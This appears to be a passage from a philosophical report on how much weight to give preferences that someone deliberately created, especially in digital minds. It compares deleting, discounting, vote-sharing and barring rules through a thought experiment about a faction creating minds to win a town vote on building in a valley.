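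Hayek's example of literature is persuasive because a teacher who gives a pupil a taste for novels also gives her something to enjoy and think about. The drug gives you only a desire and its satisfaction, and on their own these seem to add little or nothing to your life.

Parfit suggested counting only *global* preferences, which concern one's life as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction to a life with it, even though the addicted life contains more satisfied desires. This handles the drug case, but not a change that also replaces your global preferences. The online essay adapts an example from Arneson, who imagined a pill that would end his devotion to his partner Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and give him new desires that would be satisfied more fully. With his new global preferences, he might be perfectly happy with his life. Arneson thought that if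 a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

### A reply from theories that count every desire

Someone who counts every satisfied desire can question why existing desires should have priority over new ones. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a desire by changing the world to fit it or by changing the desire to fit the world. Changing the desire sometimes seems right. Zinke imagines a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't improve. A parent who encourages her interest in painting or sport is trying to replace a hopeless desire with one she can fulfil. If a couple want different honeymoons and can afford only one, it may be best for one of them to come to want the other's choice.

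Your wish not to be an addict doesn't settle the matter either. Zinke considers the objection that people have higher-order preferences against having their desires altered, and replies that one can change those preferences first. Someone who gave you the drug could also make you want to be an addict, and then you would have nothing to regret. A defender of the Summative view might add that your reluctance comes from ordinary worries about drugs, which Parfit asks you to ignore.

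But Zinke doesn't think this settles everything. She imagines a *preference adjustment machine* that deletes all your unsatisfied preferences and makes you want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already true. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, you will passionately want it to be even. A theory that values only the total amount of satisfaction implies that everyone should be connected to it. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, though she allows that some people may accept it.

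She suggests a rule for avoiding it: satisfy people's existing preferences first, and change them only if they can't be satisfied. Ann's parents could then steer her towards painting, but nobody would have to use the machine. But a theory concerned only with the amount of satisfaction gives no reason to put existing preferences first. Zinke thinks the reason must come from something else, such as autonomy or a person's being the author of her own preferences.

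The online essay defends a more general rule, which it calls a preference-affecting view, that it is good to satisfy preferences but neutral to create satisfied ones. The rule is modelled on the philosopher Jan Narveson's remark that morality is in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Creating a daily desire and then meeting it therefore does you no good, while your wish not to be an addict still counts against the injection.

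Versions of this view disagree about desires that already exist because of someone's earlier act. Suppose Parfit has injected you without your consent, and a nurse is deciding whether to give you this morning's dose. If every existing desire counts, yours gives her a reason to do it, in addition to the pain you will feel if she refuses. If the only desires that count are those that would exist whatever she does, yours still counts, because her choice this morning doesn't create it. Parfit's case therefore gives reasons against making addicts, but it doesn't show that anybody should ignore them.

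### Who pays for a manufactured want

These cases count against different things, and the person who made the want isn't always the person who holds it.

| Case | What the objection counts against | Who made the want |
|---|---|---|
| Galbraith's advertised goods | The want, as a reason to produce the goods | Mostly the companies that sell them |
| Dixit and Norman's monopolist | The part of the company's gain that comes from charging existing buyers more | The company |
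| Dworkin's Louis | His claim to more than an equal share | Louis himself |
| Parfit's drug | The supplier's claim to have benefited you | The supplier |

Only Galbraith objects to the want itself, and his objection works best against the producer's use of the want as a justification. Dixit and Norman can value the new taste exactly as the buyers do and still conclude that the company advertises too much. A government that agreed with them could tax the advertising and leave the buyers alone. If it instead counted only part of what the buyers were willing to pay for the perfume, they would have less influence on public decisions, and the company could still sell them perfume at $14.

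In the valley, penalising the holders would affect the producer more effectively, because the faction made the minds only for their votes and deleting those votes defeats its purpose. But the minds would lose their say in a decision about the place where they live because of something the faction did. A fine would fall on the right people, the faction, but it wouldn't change the vote, and a faction that valued the buildings more than the money would pay it and build. To protect the sixty without discounting the minds, the town would have to reduce the influence of the faction's own members, for instance by capping the combined weight of a creator and everyone it creates.

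## What the existing filters say about minds created with chosen preferences

Advertisers and parents influence what people want, but someone who designed a mind in software could decide in advance what it would want. The few philosophers who have written about such minds mostly ask whether creating them would be wrong, rather than how much the minds' preferences should count afterwards. Applying their arguments to aggregation therefore takes some care.

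### Cheap wishes and many copies

Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a digital mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist or that somebody press a certain red button at least once. The preference about stars is satisfied whatever a town does, so it can't affect a public decision, but the preference about the button can. Suppose a town spends $1,000 to satisfy as many equally strong preferences as possible, and an ordinary resident's preference costs $100 to satisfy. The money satisfies ten residents. If a developer then creates a thousand minds whose buttons cost $1 each to press, all the money goes to them. Louis could claim extra money under equality of welfare because his taste was expensive, but a rule that maximises satisfaction favours cheap tastes.

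Harsanyi's filter would let the button wishes through, since they contain no ill will. A filter against unreasonable wants would stop them, but the designer could switch to wants that people respect. Shulman and Bostrom think virtual reality could easily supply close analogues of love, knowledge and achievement.

A designer might also try to make the wishes extremely strong. This is harder to define, because a person's choices show only how much they want one thing compared with another. An economist can multiply all of someone's utilities by a thousand without changing any choice that person would make. Some theorists therefore rescale utilities to give each individual an equal say. In a simple version, everyone's best option scores 1 and their worst 0, so in a choice between two options a fanatical mind has no more influence than a mildly interested resident. Shulman and Bostrom object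 that such methods could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and that they ignore the emotion by which people normally judge how much someone wants something. Rescaling also doesn't limit the influence a designer gains by creating many minds, which decided the valley vote.

They look to institutions to deal with the number of minds created. If people could copy themselves, they suggest, the law might make creators share their own voting power with their copies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

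They combine this with a principle that seems to forbid origin tests. If two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. For example, the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to reduce the incentive for making them. The copies' interests would matter as much as before, but the copies would have less say in every vote, including one on the winter shutdown.

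Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold protections for humans, who might one day be outnumbered. A purpose test would treat these minds like the valley faction's, since in both cases somebody creates voters to secure a result. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that this may be objectionable and compare it with genetically engineering a child to have particular loyalties. But they note that parents can leave a child's inclinations to nature, whereas programmers have to give a machine some goals. They add that an engineered child might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the implanted loyalties, whereas a designer might be able to make a digital mind without inner conflict.

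The valley faction could cite both differences in its own defence, since it had to give its minds some goals and it gave them consistent ones. But it didn't have to give them an opinion about the valley, so the first difference is a weaker defence than it seems. Anyone who approves of the protective supermajority but condemns the faction needs another reason, such as the value of what each group of minds protects.

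### Petersen's laundry robot

In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends building robots that are as intelligent as people and designed to want to do work people find unpleasant. He distinguishes this from slavery, which he takes to involve forcing someone to work against their will. His example is a robot that loves the look and smell of clean laundry and comes to your home hoping to do some. He thinks its taste is no more arbitrary than the human taste for tea.

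He requires that the robot have this desire from the start, and considers it plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires against their will. This requirement helps him answer the objection that it would be repulsive to breed humans for menial work, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A designer harms someone by giving them lower pleasures when the same person could have had higher ones. But the laundry robot would not otherwise have existed, so its designer has only added a contented life to the world.

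Whether it is acceptable to add such lives is a question in population ethics, where Petersen sees no good answers. He also warns that people who stand to gain from robot servants will be tempted to rationalise, and he recommends a wide margin for error.

He is more confident about what people would owe the robots once they existed. The robots would be persons, and others shouldn't thwart their rational desires, at least where those desires are compatible with everyone else's. If someone invented cheap disposable clothes, it would be wrong to simply deny the laundry robot its aims. If a robot reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery. By this reasoning, a town deciding whether to close a public laundry should give the robot's wish the same weight as anyone else's.

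### Self-respect and time to reconsider

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, disagree with Petersen. One of their examples is a talking cow from a comic novel by Douglas Adams. The cow wants to be eaten and invites diners to feel how tender its rump is. It consents, but treats its own life as less important than a meal. They blame the cow's creators, not the cow, for its lack of self-respect. They propose that designers give any AI with human-level moral status a proper appreciation of its own value.

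Another example, Robo-Jeeves, is a robot butler that adopts every desire of its owner, Bertie Wooster. If Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so does Robo-Jeeves. If such robots could vote, Wooster could control eleven votes by buying ten of them. Ronald Dworkin thought that an athlete's preference is counted twice when his admirers want him to get what he wants. Robo-Jeeves differs from those admirers in having no opinions of its own.

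Schwitzgebel and Garza find a third case harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft built to plunge joyfully into the Sun for science. Second Probe has the same desires, but it grew up among other robots, met people with different values and chose solar science after long thought. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more autonomous, and they recommend that designers give AIs time to explore their values and possibly change them. They doubt that the cow can properly consent, because it never had this opportunity.

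Such a rule would make it harder to tilt the valley vote. Suppose the faction had to let its minds reconsider, and three in ten changed sides. Every ten minds would then add seven votes for building and three against, a net gain of four. The faction would need more than fifty minds to overcome the margin of twenty, instead of more than twenty. It could still win if it could create that many, and the minds that kept their view would have a good answer to anyone who called it merely implanted, because they had reconsidered it.

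In later work, *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asks what a mature mind should be like, whatever its history. His main example is Klara, a robot companion in a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, who would gladly die to make a girl's life modestly better. He thinks self-respect is valuable in itself, so Klara's happiness doesn't excuse her manufacturer. He supports this by asking readers to imagine a being that fails to see its own worth, and then to change only that, expecting them to agree that the change improves the world. He admits that the argument has no force for readers who don't share the intuition, and that a classical utilitarian would probably welcome a world full of delighted servants.

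He contrasts Klara with a man he knows who has tidied a university cafeteria since the 1980s and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. The man serves other people without ranking his own interests below theirs. A robot that chose the same life for the same reasons would also have self-respect, and it would quit if conditions became bad.

This argument gives the town no reason to reduce Klara's vote. Schwitzgebel objects that she values herself too little, and a discount would lead everyone else to undervalue her too. In an earlier paper that also counts against a discount, *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people would probably owe more to such AIs than to human strangers if they had created them, much as parents owe more to their children.

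### Whose interest explains the want

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) makes the argument closest to an origin test. Bales considers AIs that are about as sophisticated as humans, enjoy their work, could leave at any time and want nothing except to serve. He argues that creating them would impair their autonomy in two ways. First, their aims all depend on someone else's, since such an AI wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. Second, they have their desires because having them serves their creator's interests. Bales thinks this second fact impairs autonomy whatever the desires are for.

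Bales has to explain why other outside causes don't also undermine autonomy, since all human desires have them. He takes an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises a student called Beth to make her as industrious as her classmate Ann. The two become alike in the relevant respects, but only Beth has lost autonomy. Mele's explanation, applied to the servants, is that they can't shed a desire their creator implanted. Bales prefers to say that an influence is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for someone's agency, as when a creator treats a mind as a tool. He suspects that a mind could keep its autonomy if its designer chose its goals for the sake of its own flourishing and left it free to decide how to pursue them.

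The valley minds want building because that serves the faction, so Bales's second point applies to them directly. The first may not, since the minds could have friends and hobbies unrelated to the faction. Bales allows that an AI with a wide range of desires, many of which it could drop, might remain autonomous even if its designer made sure it served humans to some extent.

Petersen's defenders could reply that the servant isn't worse off, because otherwise it wouldn't exist. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may wrong her even if she isn't harmed. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. He thinks this is wrong even if the child would rather exist as a slave than not exist.

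Bales says his question is about creating servants, not about how to treat those that already exist. Even if a wish should never have been created, it doesn't follow that it can be left out of the count. In Kavka's case, the parents' wrong gives the child a stronger claim to help from everyone else.

### What a designed endorsement proves

A preference can be evidence about what is good for its holder, and it can be a claim on other people. When a designer has chosen both a mind's wish and its approval of that wish, the preference can clearly have one of these roles without the other.

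Suppose a developer trains servant minds to say that they are content. The training works on 99 percent of minds whose lives are good and on 95 percent of those whose lives are bad, and an inspector initially thinks a mind is equally likely to have a good life or a bad one. If a mind says it is content, the probability that its life is good rises only to about 51 percent (odds of 99 to 95). If it complains, the probability that its life is bad rises to about 83 percent (odds of 5 to 1). The inspector should therefore give little weight to a mind's claim to be content and a lot to a complaint.

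Bostrom and Shulman reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They say informed consent can't reliably protect even very capable AIs when somebody has engineered the consent. They want designers to create minds that would approve of having been created, but to avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve.

If an owner locks the laundry robot out of the laundry, the robot doesn't get what it wants, whoever gave it that want. The inspector can doubt that laundry makes for a good life and still count the robot's frustration against locking it out. She does need to establish that the robot really wants to do laundry and hasn't just learned to say so, but discounting the preference for its origin wouldn't settle that.

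AI developers may have to deal with both issues. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance that someone would create one by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050, though the sample probably overrepresented people who find the idea plausible. Most of the experts expected a sizable number of these systems to claim consistently that they had experiences or deserved legal protection or rights. According to Caviola and Saad, Anthropic had published a welfare assessment of one of its models in a system card, the report released with a model. They knew of no other leading developer that had publicly acknowledged that current methods might produce digital minds.

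An assessment that relied on a model's own statements would face the inspector's problem, because training helped produce those statements. Bostrom and Shulman propose a safeguard that could reduce this difficulty, in which an earlier saved state of a digital mind observes the effects of a change and then approves or vetoes it. A developer could likewise ask a version of the model saved before some stage of training what it thinks of the later version. This would help only if the earlier version already had reasonably settled preferences, and its approval would also be partly a product of training.

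### Four minds and four filters

Four examples show how the existing filters would treat designed preferences. The faction makes the first mind to vote for building on the valley. A family buys the second, a butler like Robo-Jeeves, to do housework, and it wants whatever the family wants. A lonely man makes the third to share his hatred of the people who live by the river. A researcher studying memory gives the fourth an ordinary mix of tastes without considering the valley, and it happens to want houses there.

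| Mind | Harsanyi's content test | Elster's condition | Enoch's criterion | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made to vote for building | Counts | Counts | Discounts only if making it this way wronged the mind | Excludes its wish about the valley |
| Made to enjoy service | Counts | Counts | Discounts if Bales is right about servants | Counts |
| Made to hate a group | Excludes its hostile wishes | Counts | Discounts only if making it this way wronged the mind | Counts |
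| Made with no purpose regarding the vote | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Elster's condition excludes none of these minds' preferences, because none of the minds ever ranked the options differently. Of the other tests for deprived preferences, Khader's may not apply to the first mind, because that mind may be flourishing, and Colburn's doesn't apply if the faction has told the mind its whole plan. Pettigrew's comes closer to working, because a mind has no part in forming a want that somebody installs in advance. But that is equally true of the researcher's mind, so the test can't single out the faction's.

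Only the purpose test clearly excludes the first mind's wish. Enoch's criterion concerns wrongs to the preference's holder, but the most obvious victims of the faction are the sixty. To apply it, someone would have to argue that the mind itself had a right not to be made as a tool. Bales gives such an argument, but it is strongest for a mind with no other aims.

The purpose test needs a limit, however. The faction wants its minds to be running on polling day, so it may also give them a strong wish to survive, and that wish too would be designed to change the result. If the town excluded every wish designed for this purpose, it would also ignore the minds' objection to the winter shutdown. The test should therefore apply only to their wish about the decision the faction was trying to win.

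The butler passes the purpose test because the family wanted help with the housework. But a family with ten butlers controls ten extra votes, whether it planned to or not. Dworkin's filter would exclude the butler's support for the family's side but would count Petersen's robot's vote against closing the laundry, because the robot wants to do laundry itself.

Harsanyi's test excludes the third mind's hostile wishes, as it would a human bigot's. The purpose test does not exclude them, because the lonely man made the mind for company and was not thinking about votes.

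All four filters count the mind the researcher created, but twenty-one minds like it would overturn the vote just as surely as the faction's minds would. If the sixty object to this result too, they are objecting to the number of newcomers, which a filter on preferences can't address.

### The woman who eats last and the mind that votes to build

The best case for treating the faction's minds like people with adaptive preferences is that somebody else's interest explains what they want. The woman who eats last learned to put men first in a society where men benefit from it. If she votes to give the grain ration to household heads, the same people benefit. The faction's minds likewise want what suits the faction, and their votes deliver it. The connection is closer in the valley, because the faction intended this result and perhaps nobody in the village did.

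The comparison's weakest point is that discounting a mind's wish wouldn't free anybody. If the council secured equal rations against the woman's wishes, she would at least get more to eat. The valley mind may lack nothing, and it has no earlier self to restore. Bales similarly notes that internalised oppression plausibly explains the wants of a servile human but not those of an AI. Shulman and Bostrom's second point also applies, since a mind without inner conflict has no suppressed inclinations to release. If the town discounts the mind's vote, the sixty benefit and the mind only loses, so the town has to justify the discount by what it owes the sixty.

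This difference disappears if the faction alters minds that already exist. Suppose twenty-one digital residents love hiking, and the faction secretly reprogrammes them to want houses. Petersen calls this kind of change plainly wrong, and Bales observes that AIs could undergo something similar if training changed their desires. Elster's condition would still miss the reprogramming, since the residents' options never changed. But the residents have earlier selves, and the town can ask them if saved copies exist. If the town replaced the altered votes with the copies' answers, the valley would stay wild by eighty-one votes to forty.

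## Rules that limit the creator's influence

The sixty residents who want the valley kept wild need a rule that stops a faction from manufacturing votes without affecting anyone else's vote. The town has four main options. It can ignore the wish that the faction planted in the minds it created, count that wish at a reduced weight, make the new minds share their creators' existing votes, or protect the minds' welfare but give them no say about the valley.

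Shulman and Bostrom have published a version of the sharing rule for people who copy themselves. Except for points credited to a named source, the comparison of the four rules is original to this report, including the arithmetic, the loopholes and the verdicts on human cases.

### How many minds a discount can stop

Suppose the faction makes N new minds and the town gives each planted wish about the valley a weight of w. The builders then have 40 + wN votes against sixty, so they win once

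w × N > 20.

At full weight they need 21 minds, at half weight 41, at one tenth 201 and at one hundredth 2,001. Chang pointed out, about persecutors and their victims, that large enough numbers can overcome any given intensity. Large enough numbers can likewise make up for any fixed positive weight, however small.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, considers discounting an AI system's vote because its personhood is in doubt, not because its wishes were planted. He imagines a society that thinks an AI system is 15 percent likely to be a person and gives it 15 percent of a vote. If the system is a person, this makes it a second-class citizen. If it isn't, he warns, 15 percent of a vote "could still wreak havoc", and in the valley 134 such systems would be enough to do so.

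A discount makes winning more expensive. If a mind costs $500 to run until polling day, the faction pays $10,500 for the 21 minds it needs to win at full weight, and $100,500 for the 201 it needs at one-tenth weight. The higher cost would deter a faction that expected to earn $50,000 from the houses, but not one that expected to earn a million. The price of a mind may also fall. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer hardware has become enormously cheaper over time, and a tenfold drop would cut the cost of 201 minds to $10,050.

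The town could give each planted wish less weight as the number of minds grows. If all the planted wishes together never counted for more than ten votes, the builders could not get past fifty votes. But ten extra votes for the losing side would still reverse a fifty-four to forty-six decision by the original hundred, so a cap protects only decisions won by a margin larger than the cap.

Officials who discount a wish need the same evidence as officials who delete it, because both have to show that someone planted it. The advantage of discounting is that if the officials are wrong, a mind that came to its view by itself loses half its say on the valley instead of all of it.

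### Deleting the planted wish

If the town deletes the wish from the count, w is zero and the vote to keep the valley wild wins sixty to forty, no matter how many minds the faction makes. Officials have to decide whether someone designed the wish to win this vote. They can look for evidence in the mind or in its maker's records.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) gives a reason not to filter preferences by examining minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar build on the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of the good life is a free and equal member of society. They argue that an AI system could meet this standard without having feelings, although they don't think any current system does. On their reading of Rawls, a state fails to respect its citizens if it examines their inner lives to decide how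 much their claims are worth. One of their examples is an official weighing one person's desire for a nature reserve against another's equally strong desire for a golf course. They are criticising utilitarian calculation and tests for sentience, and don't discuss filters on votes, but an official who searches a mind for planted wishes examines its inner life in much the same way.

Examining the faction's contracts and design files avoids this objection. It also focuses the investigation on the faction's wrongdoing, though the mind still bears the consequence.

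How much an innocent mind loses when its planted wish is removed depends on how the town decides. Suppose a mind has a planted wish for houses, with a strength of 1, and has since come to enjoy the river, which gives it a wish of strength 0.4 to keep the valley wild. If officials add up strengths, they can delete the planted wish and still count the 0.4 for the wild valley. If the town holds a ballot, the mind can only vote one way, and it votes to build because that wish is stronger. To remove the planted wish, the clerk has to discard the whole ballot, so the mind's own wish isn't counted either.

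A careful faction can gain votes without designing anyone's preferences. Suppose one in four minds with randomly assigned tastes would want houses. The faction could create eighty-four, keep the twenty-one that want houses and shut down the rest before polling day. It would then have chosen the voters without choosing what any of them wanted. Officials would have to treat this selection as equivalent to design, though it would be harder to prove. A faction could also hide its purpose by saying that it needed gardeners, or by creating the minds years before anyone proposed a vote.

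### Sharing the creators' votes

If ten of the forty builders made the new minds, a sharing rule would give those ten and the minds they made ten votes between them. With twenty-one minds, thirty-one voters share the ten votes, and each has about 0.32 of a vote. With a thousand minds, each has about 0.01. The total stays at forty votes either way.

*Ideas wanted*, a discussion on Less Wrong, asked what would happen to democracy if people could run as software and copy themselves. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute planned to study the question and wanted suggestions. One commenter proposed splitting a person's voting power with each copy they made, "electronic or flesh", so that copying never increased the total. He reasoned that if copies start out with their original's opinions, the balance between parties changes only when somebody changes their mind.

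Sharing also reduces the problem of counting voters, which the other rules leave open. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that "one person, one vote" assumes people are easy to count, and that an AI system able to duplicate itself and merge the duplicates breaks this assumption. Caviola and Saad mention further complications, such as copies that run only now and then. Under a sharing rule, if the creators and their creations all agree, the group gets ten votes however many members it has. The town has to count individuals only when members disagree and the ten votes must be divided between them.

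Officials who apply this rule need to know only who created whom, so they don't have to judge anyone's wants or motives. The creators lose influence too, since each one's vote falls from 1 to 0.32.

An innocent mind loses more under this rule than under deletion, because its vote shrinks on every question. This could decide the vote on the proposal to switch the minds off every winter. If the ten creators are among the forty-five residents who oppose it, the group's ten votes are already on that side, so the minds add nothing and the proposal passes. With full votes, the minds would have defeated it. A town that adopts sharing therefore needs a separate guarantee that no vote can switch the minds off, which is an output filter of the kind Goodin wanted to keep as a backup.

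The rule would also apply to the researcher who made a mind without thinking about the valley. The researcher and the mind would each have half a vote, although neither had tried to influence anything.

Sharing votes gives creators a reason to make obedient minds that never reconsider their preferences. If seven of the twenty-one minds came to prefer a wild valley, they would take about 2.3 of the group's ten votes with them. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend making minds that can reconsider.

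The faction can't gain votes by making more minds, so its best way around the rule is to use other people's votes. Suppose eleven of the sixty take money to act as creators of ninety-nine minds each, all of which want houses. Each keeps a hundredth of a vote, and the minds share the rest. The builders then win by about 50.9 to 49.1. The town could punish this as vote-buying. A harder case is a company from another town that makes minds and sends them to live in the valley. If the minds share their creator's votes, they have none, because the company has no vote in the town. If the town treats them as ordinary newcomers with a full vote each, the faction will hire the company.

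### Protecting the minds without giving them a say

Under the fourth rule, minds made to win a decision take no part in it, but the town still takes harm to them into account, keeps them running through the winter and lets them vote on everything else. A similar rule stops a councillor who owns a field from voting on whether to allow building there.

The comparison is less reassuring for a mind that lives in the town. The councillor represents other residents' interests and will vote again next month. The mind may need a home, and when the town decides where to build homes, the mind has to rely on officials to estimate what would be good for it.

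*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for some of the protections the minds would need. It favours negative rights, which require others to leave digital people alone, such as rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. In the valley, for example, minds that can own property could save their wages and buy the land.

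Counting the minds' welfare can also bring the planted wish back in. A faction could make minds that suffer badly if the valley stays wild. The town has promised to count their suffering, and with enough minds that suffering will outweigh everything else. Deletion has the same weakness if officials remove the wish but still count the minds' distress at not getting it.

The town could treat the suffering as a harm that the faction did to the minds it created. It could offer the minds help, including a change to the wish if they agree to one, and charge the faction for it. Requiring a bond in advance could make sure the money is there. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, and suggest that the law might require would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs.

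A faction could also make minds to elect a council that favours building, rather than to vote on the valley itself. To stop this, the town would have to bar the minds from council elections as well, which would take away most of their political influence. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions, related somewhat as nations are. That would give the minds a government of their own, but it wouldn't settle who decides about a valley that both groups use.

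### The same rules for humans

Four human voters who favour building provide a test of whether the rules would affect ordinary people's votes. One grew up in a sect that wants a temple in the valley. Another is one of eight children whose parents had a large family to win elections. A third changed sides after the builders spread a false story that the valley was about to flood. The last has always been poor, has never had a free day for walking, and is content to do without the valley.

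Deletion, discounting and barring all depend on whether someone produced the want, or the person, to win the vote, so they apply to the same people and differ only in how much they take away.

| Voter | Do these three rules apply? | Possible reason for reducing the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in a sect | Only if the sect raised her to win votes | Her own good, or fairness to others if the sect wanted votes |
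| One of eight children raised to win elections | Yes | Fairness to others and the parents' wrong |
| Convinced by the flood story | Yes | Fairness to others and the campaigners' wrong |
| Poor and content | No | His own good |

Nobody deliberately gave the poor man his preference, so a council that wanted to reduce the weight of his vote would have to argue that this was for his own good. None of the four rules relies on that argument. For the same reason, the rules would not reduce the weight of the vote of the woman from the sect if her parents cared only about her soul.

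The case of the man who believed the flood story is a serious problem for these rules. The campaigners wanted to change the result, but so does anyone who hands out an honest leaflet. If officials deleted every vote that someone had won on purpose, they would delete most votes in any election. The town could limit the rules to wants that a maker fixed before the holder existed. That would exempt all four people, since parents and campaigners can influence a want but can't settle it in advance. The town could then respond to the false story by fining the campaigners and telling voters the truth.

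In the large family example, the parents and their eight grown children have ten votes if no rule applies. Deleting or barring the children's votes leaves two, and because the parents aimed to influence every election, the children could never vote. Counting the children's votes at half weight leaves six. Sharing gives the ten people two votes in total, or a fifth of a vote each.

A sharing rule that treated parents as creators would apply to every human voter, whatever their upbringing. It would also produce strange results over time. If a couple's two votes passed to their children, an only child would end up with two votes and each of eight siblings with a quarter of one. In *Give Parents the Vote*, the legal scholars Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) would move votes in the other direction, by letting parents vote on their children's behalf. They point out that children are 23 percent of American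 citizens and count when officials draw electoral districts, but have no votes. They think this gives children's interests too little weight. Under their proposal, a couple with eight children would have ten votes while all the children were minors.

Shulman and Bostrom test rules about digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans in similar circumstances. The relevant humans here are the ones with the reactor, not ordinary parents, who wait eighteen years for each new voter and can't be sure how that voter will vote. If two of the eight children voted against their parents, the plan would gain a net four votes instead of eight. A sharing rule could therefore apply only to people who can produce voters quickly, digital or human, and exempt present-day families.

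Any exemption from vote sharing has to limit the number of new full votes in the town as a whole, not the number per creator. If everyone could create one mind without sharing a vote, twenty-one of the forty builders could make one each, and the town would vote sixty-one to sixty to build on the valley.

With that limit, sharing combined with a guarantee of the minds' welfare suits the valley best. It works however many minds there are, doesn't require anyone to search a mind for planted wishes, and leaves all four human voters alone. It is justified by fairness to the other residents, so nobody has to prove that a creator had bad motives.

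### Two objections

One objection is that humans also get their wants from other people, so it is arbitrary to penalise minds for having wants that somebody gave them. This is a strong objection to deletion and discounting, because officials must explain why a designer's influence disqualifies a want when a parent's or a preacher's doesn't. They can say that a designer has more control, but control comes in degrees, and some sects have a great deal of it. Sharing avoids the comparison because it responds to the new votes that the faction adds, and it would treat the minds the same way if their wants were entirely their own. A preacher who converts a neighbour only changes how one existing vote is cast, and the neighbour could have refused.

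The other objection is that sharing punishes the minds for what their creators did. The minds didn't choose to be created, yet each has less than a third of an ordinary vote. The fact that they never had a full vote to lose doesn't answer this objection, because the same was true of people born into a disenfranchised caste.

A better reply is that somebody has to lose influence when a faction adds voters. If the twenty-one minds get full votes, each original resident's share falls from one in 100 to one in 121, and the sixty lose the valley. It is fairer for the creators to bear this loss than for the sixty, but the creators can't bear all of it. Another commenter in *Ideas wanted* suggested that anyone who makes an illegal clone should have their own rights transferred to the clone. If the ten creators gave all their votes to the twenty-one minds, each mind would have about 0.48 of a vote,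 which is more than 0.32 but still less than half. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't help against someone who designs a servile mind. Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility of penalizing creators when the minds themselves would sacrifice anything for the cause.

The objection is strongest when people share more than votes. One participant in the Less Wrong discussion asked how somebody's hundred clones would live, since a hundredth of a person's property and of a guaranteed minimum income might be too little. Schwitzgebel describes the same difficulty for a being that divides and merges at will. If every copy gets a full share, the being can divide whenever that would win it an election. If the copies have one share between them, those that want independent lives will be poor and underrepresented, or will have to merge again, which might resemble death. The town can avoid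 the poverty by sharing only votes and giving each mind its own food, power and legal protection. The minds would still be underrepresented, which breaks the condition that a filter should leave people with an equal say overall.

The town could eventually meet that condition by making the arrangement temporary. *Ideas wanted* discusses giving copies a vote after a waiting period. One contributor compared this to children, whose parents teach them their values long before they can vote. Another thought a test of how far a copy had diverged from its original would be too easy to cheat. A waiting period alone wouldn't protect the sixty, since all twenty-one minds would finish it together. Instead, the town could choose one created mind by lot each year and give it a full vote. If none of the minds or the original residents changed sides, the faction would need twenty-one years to win, three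 years longer than a human child takes to reach voting age.
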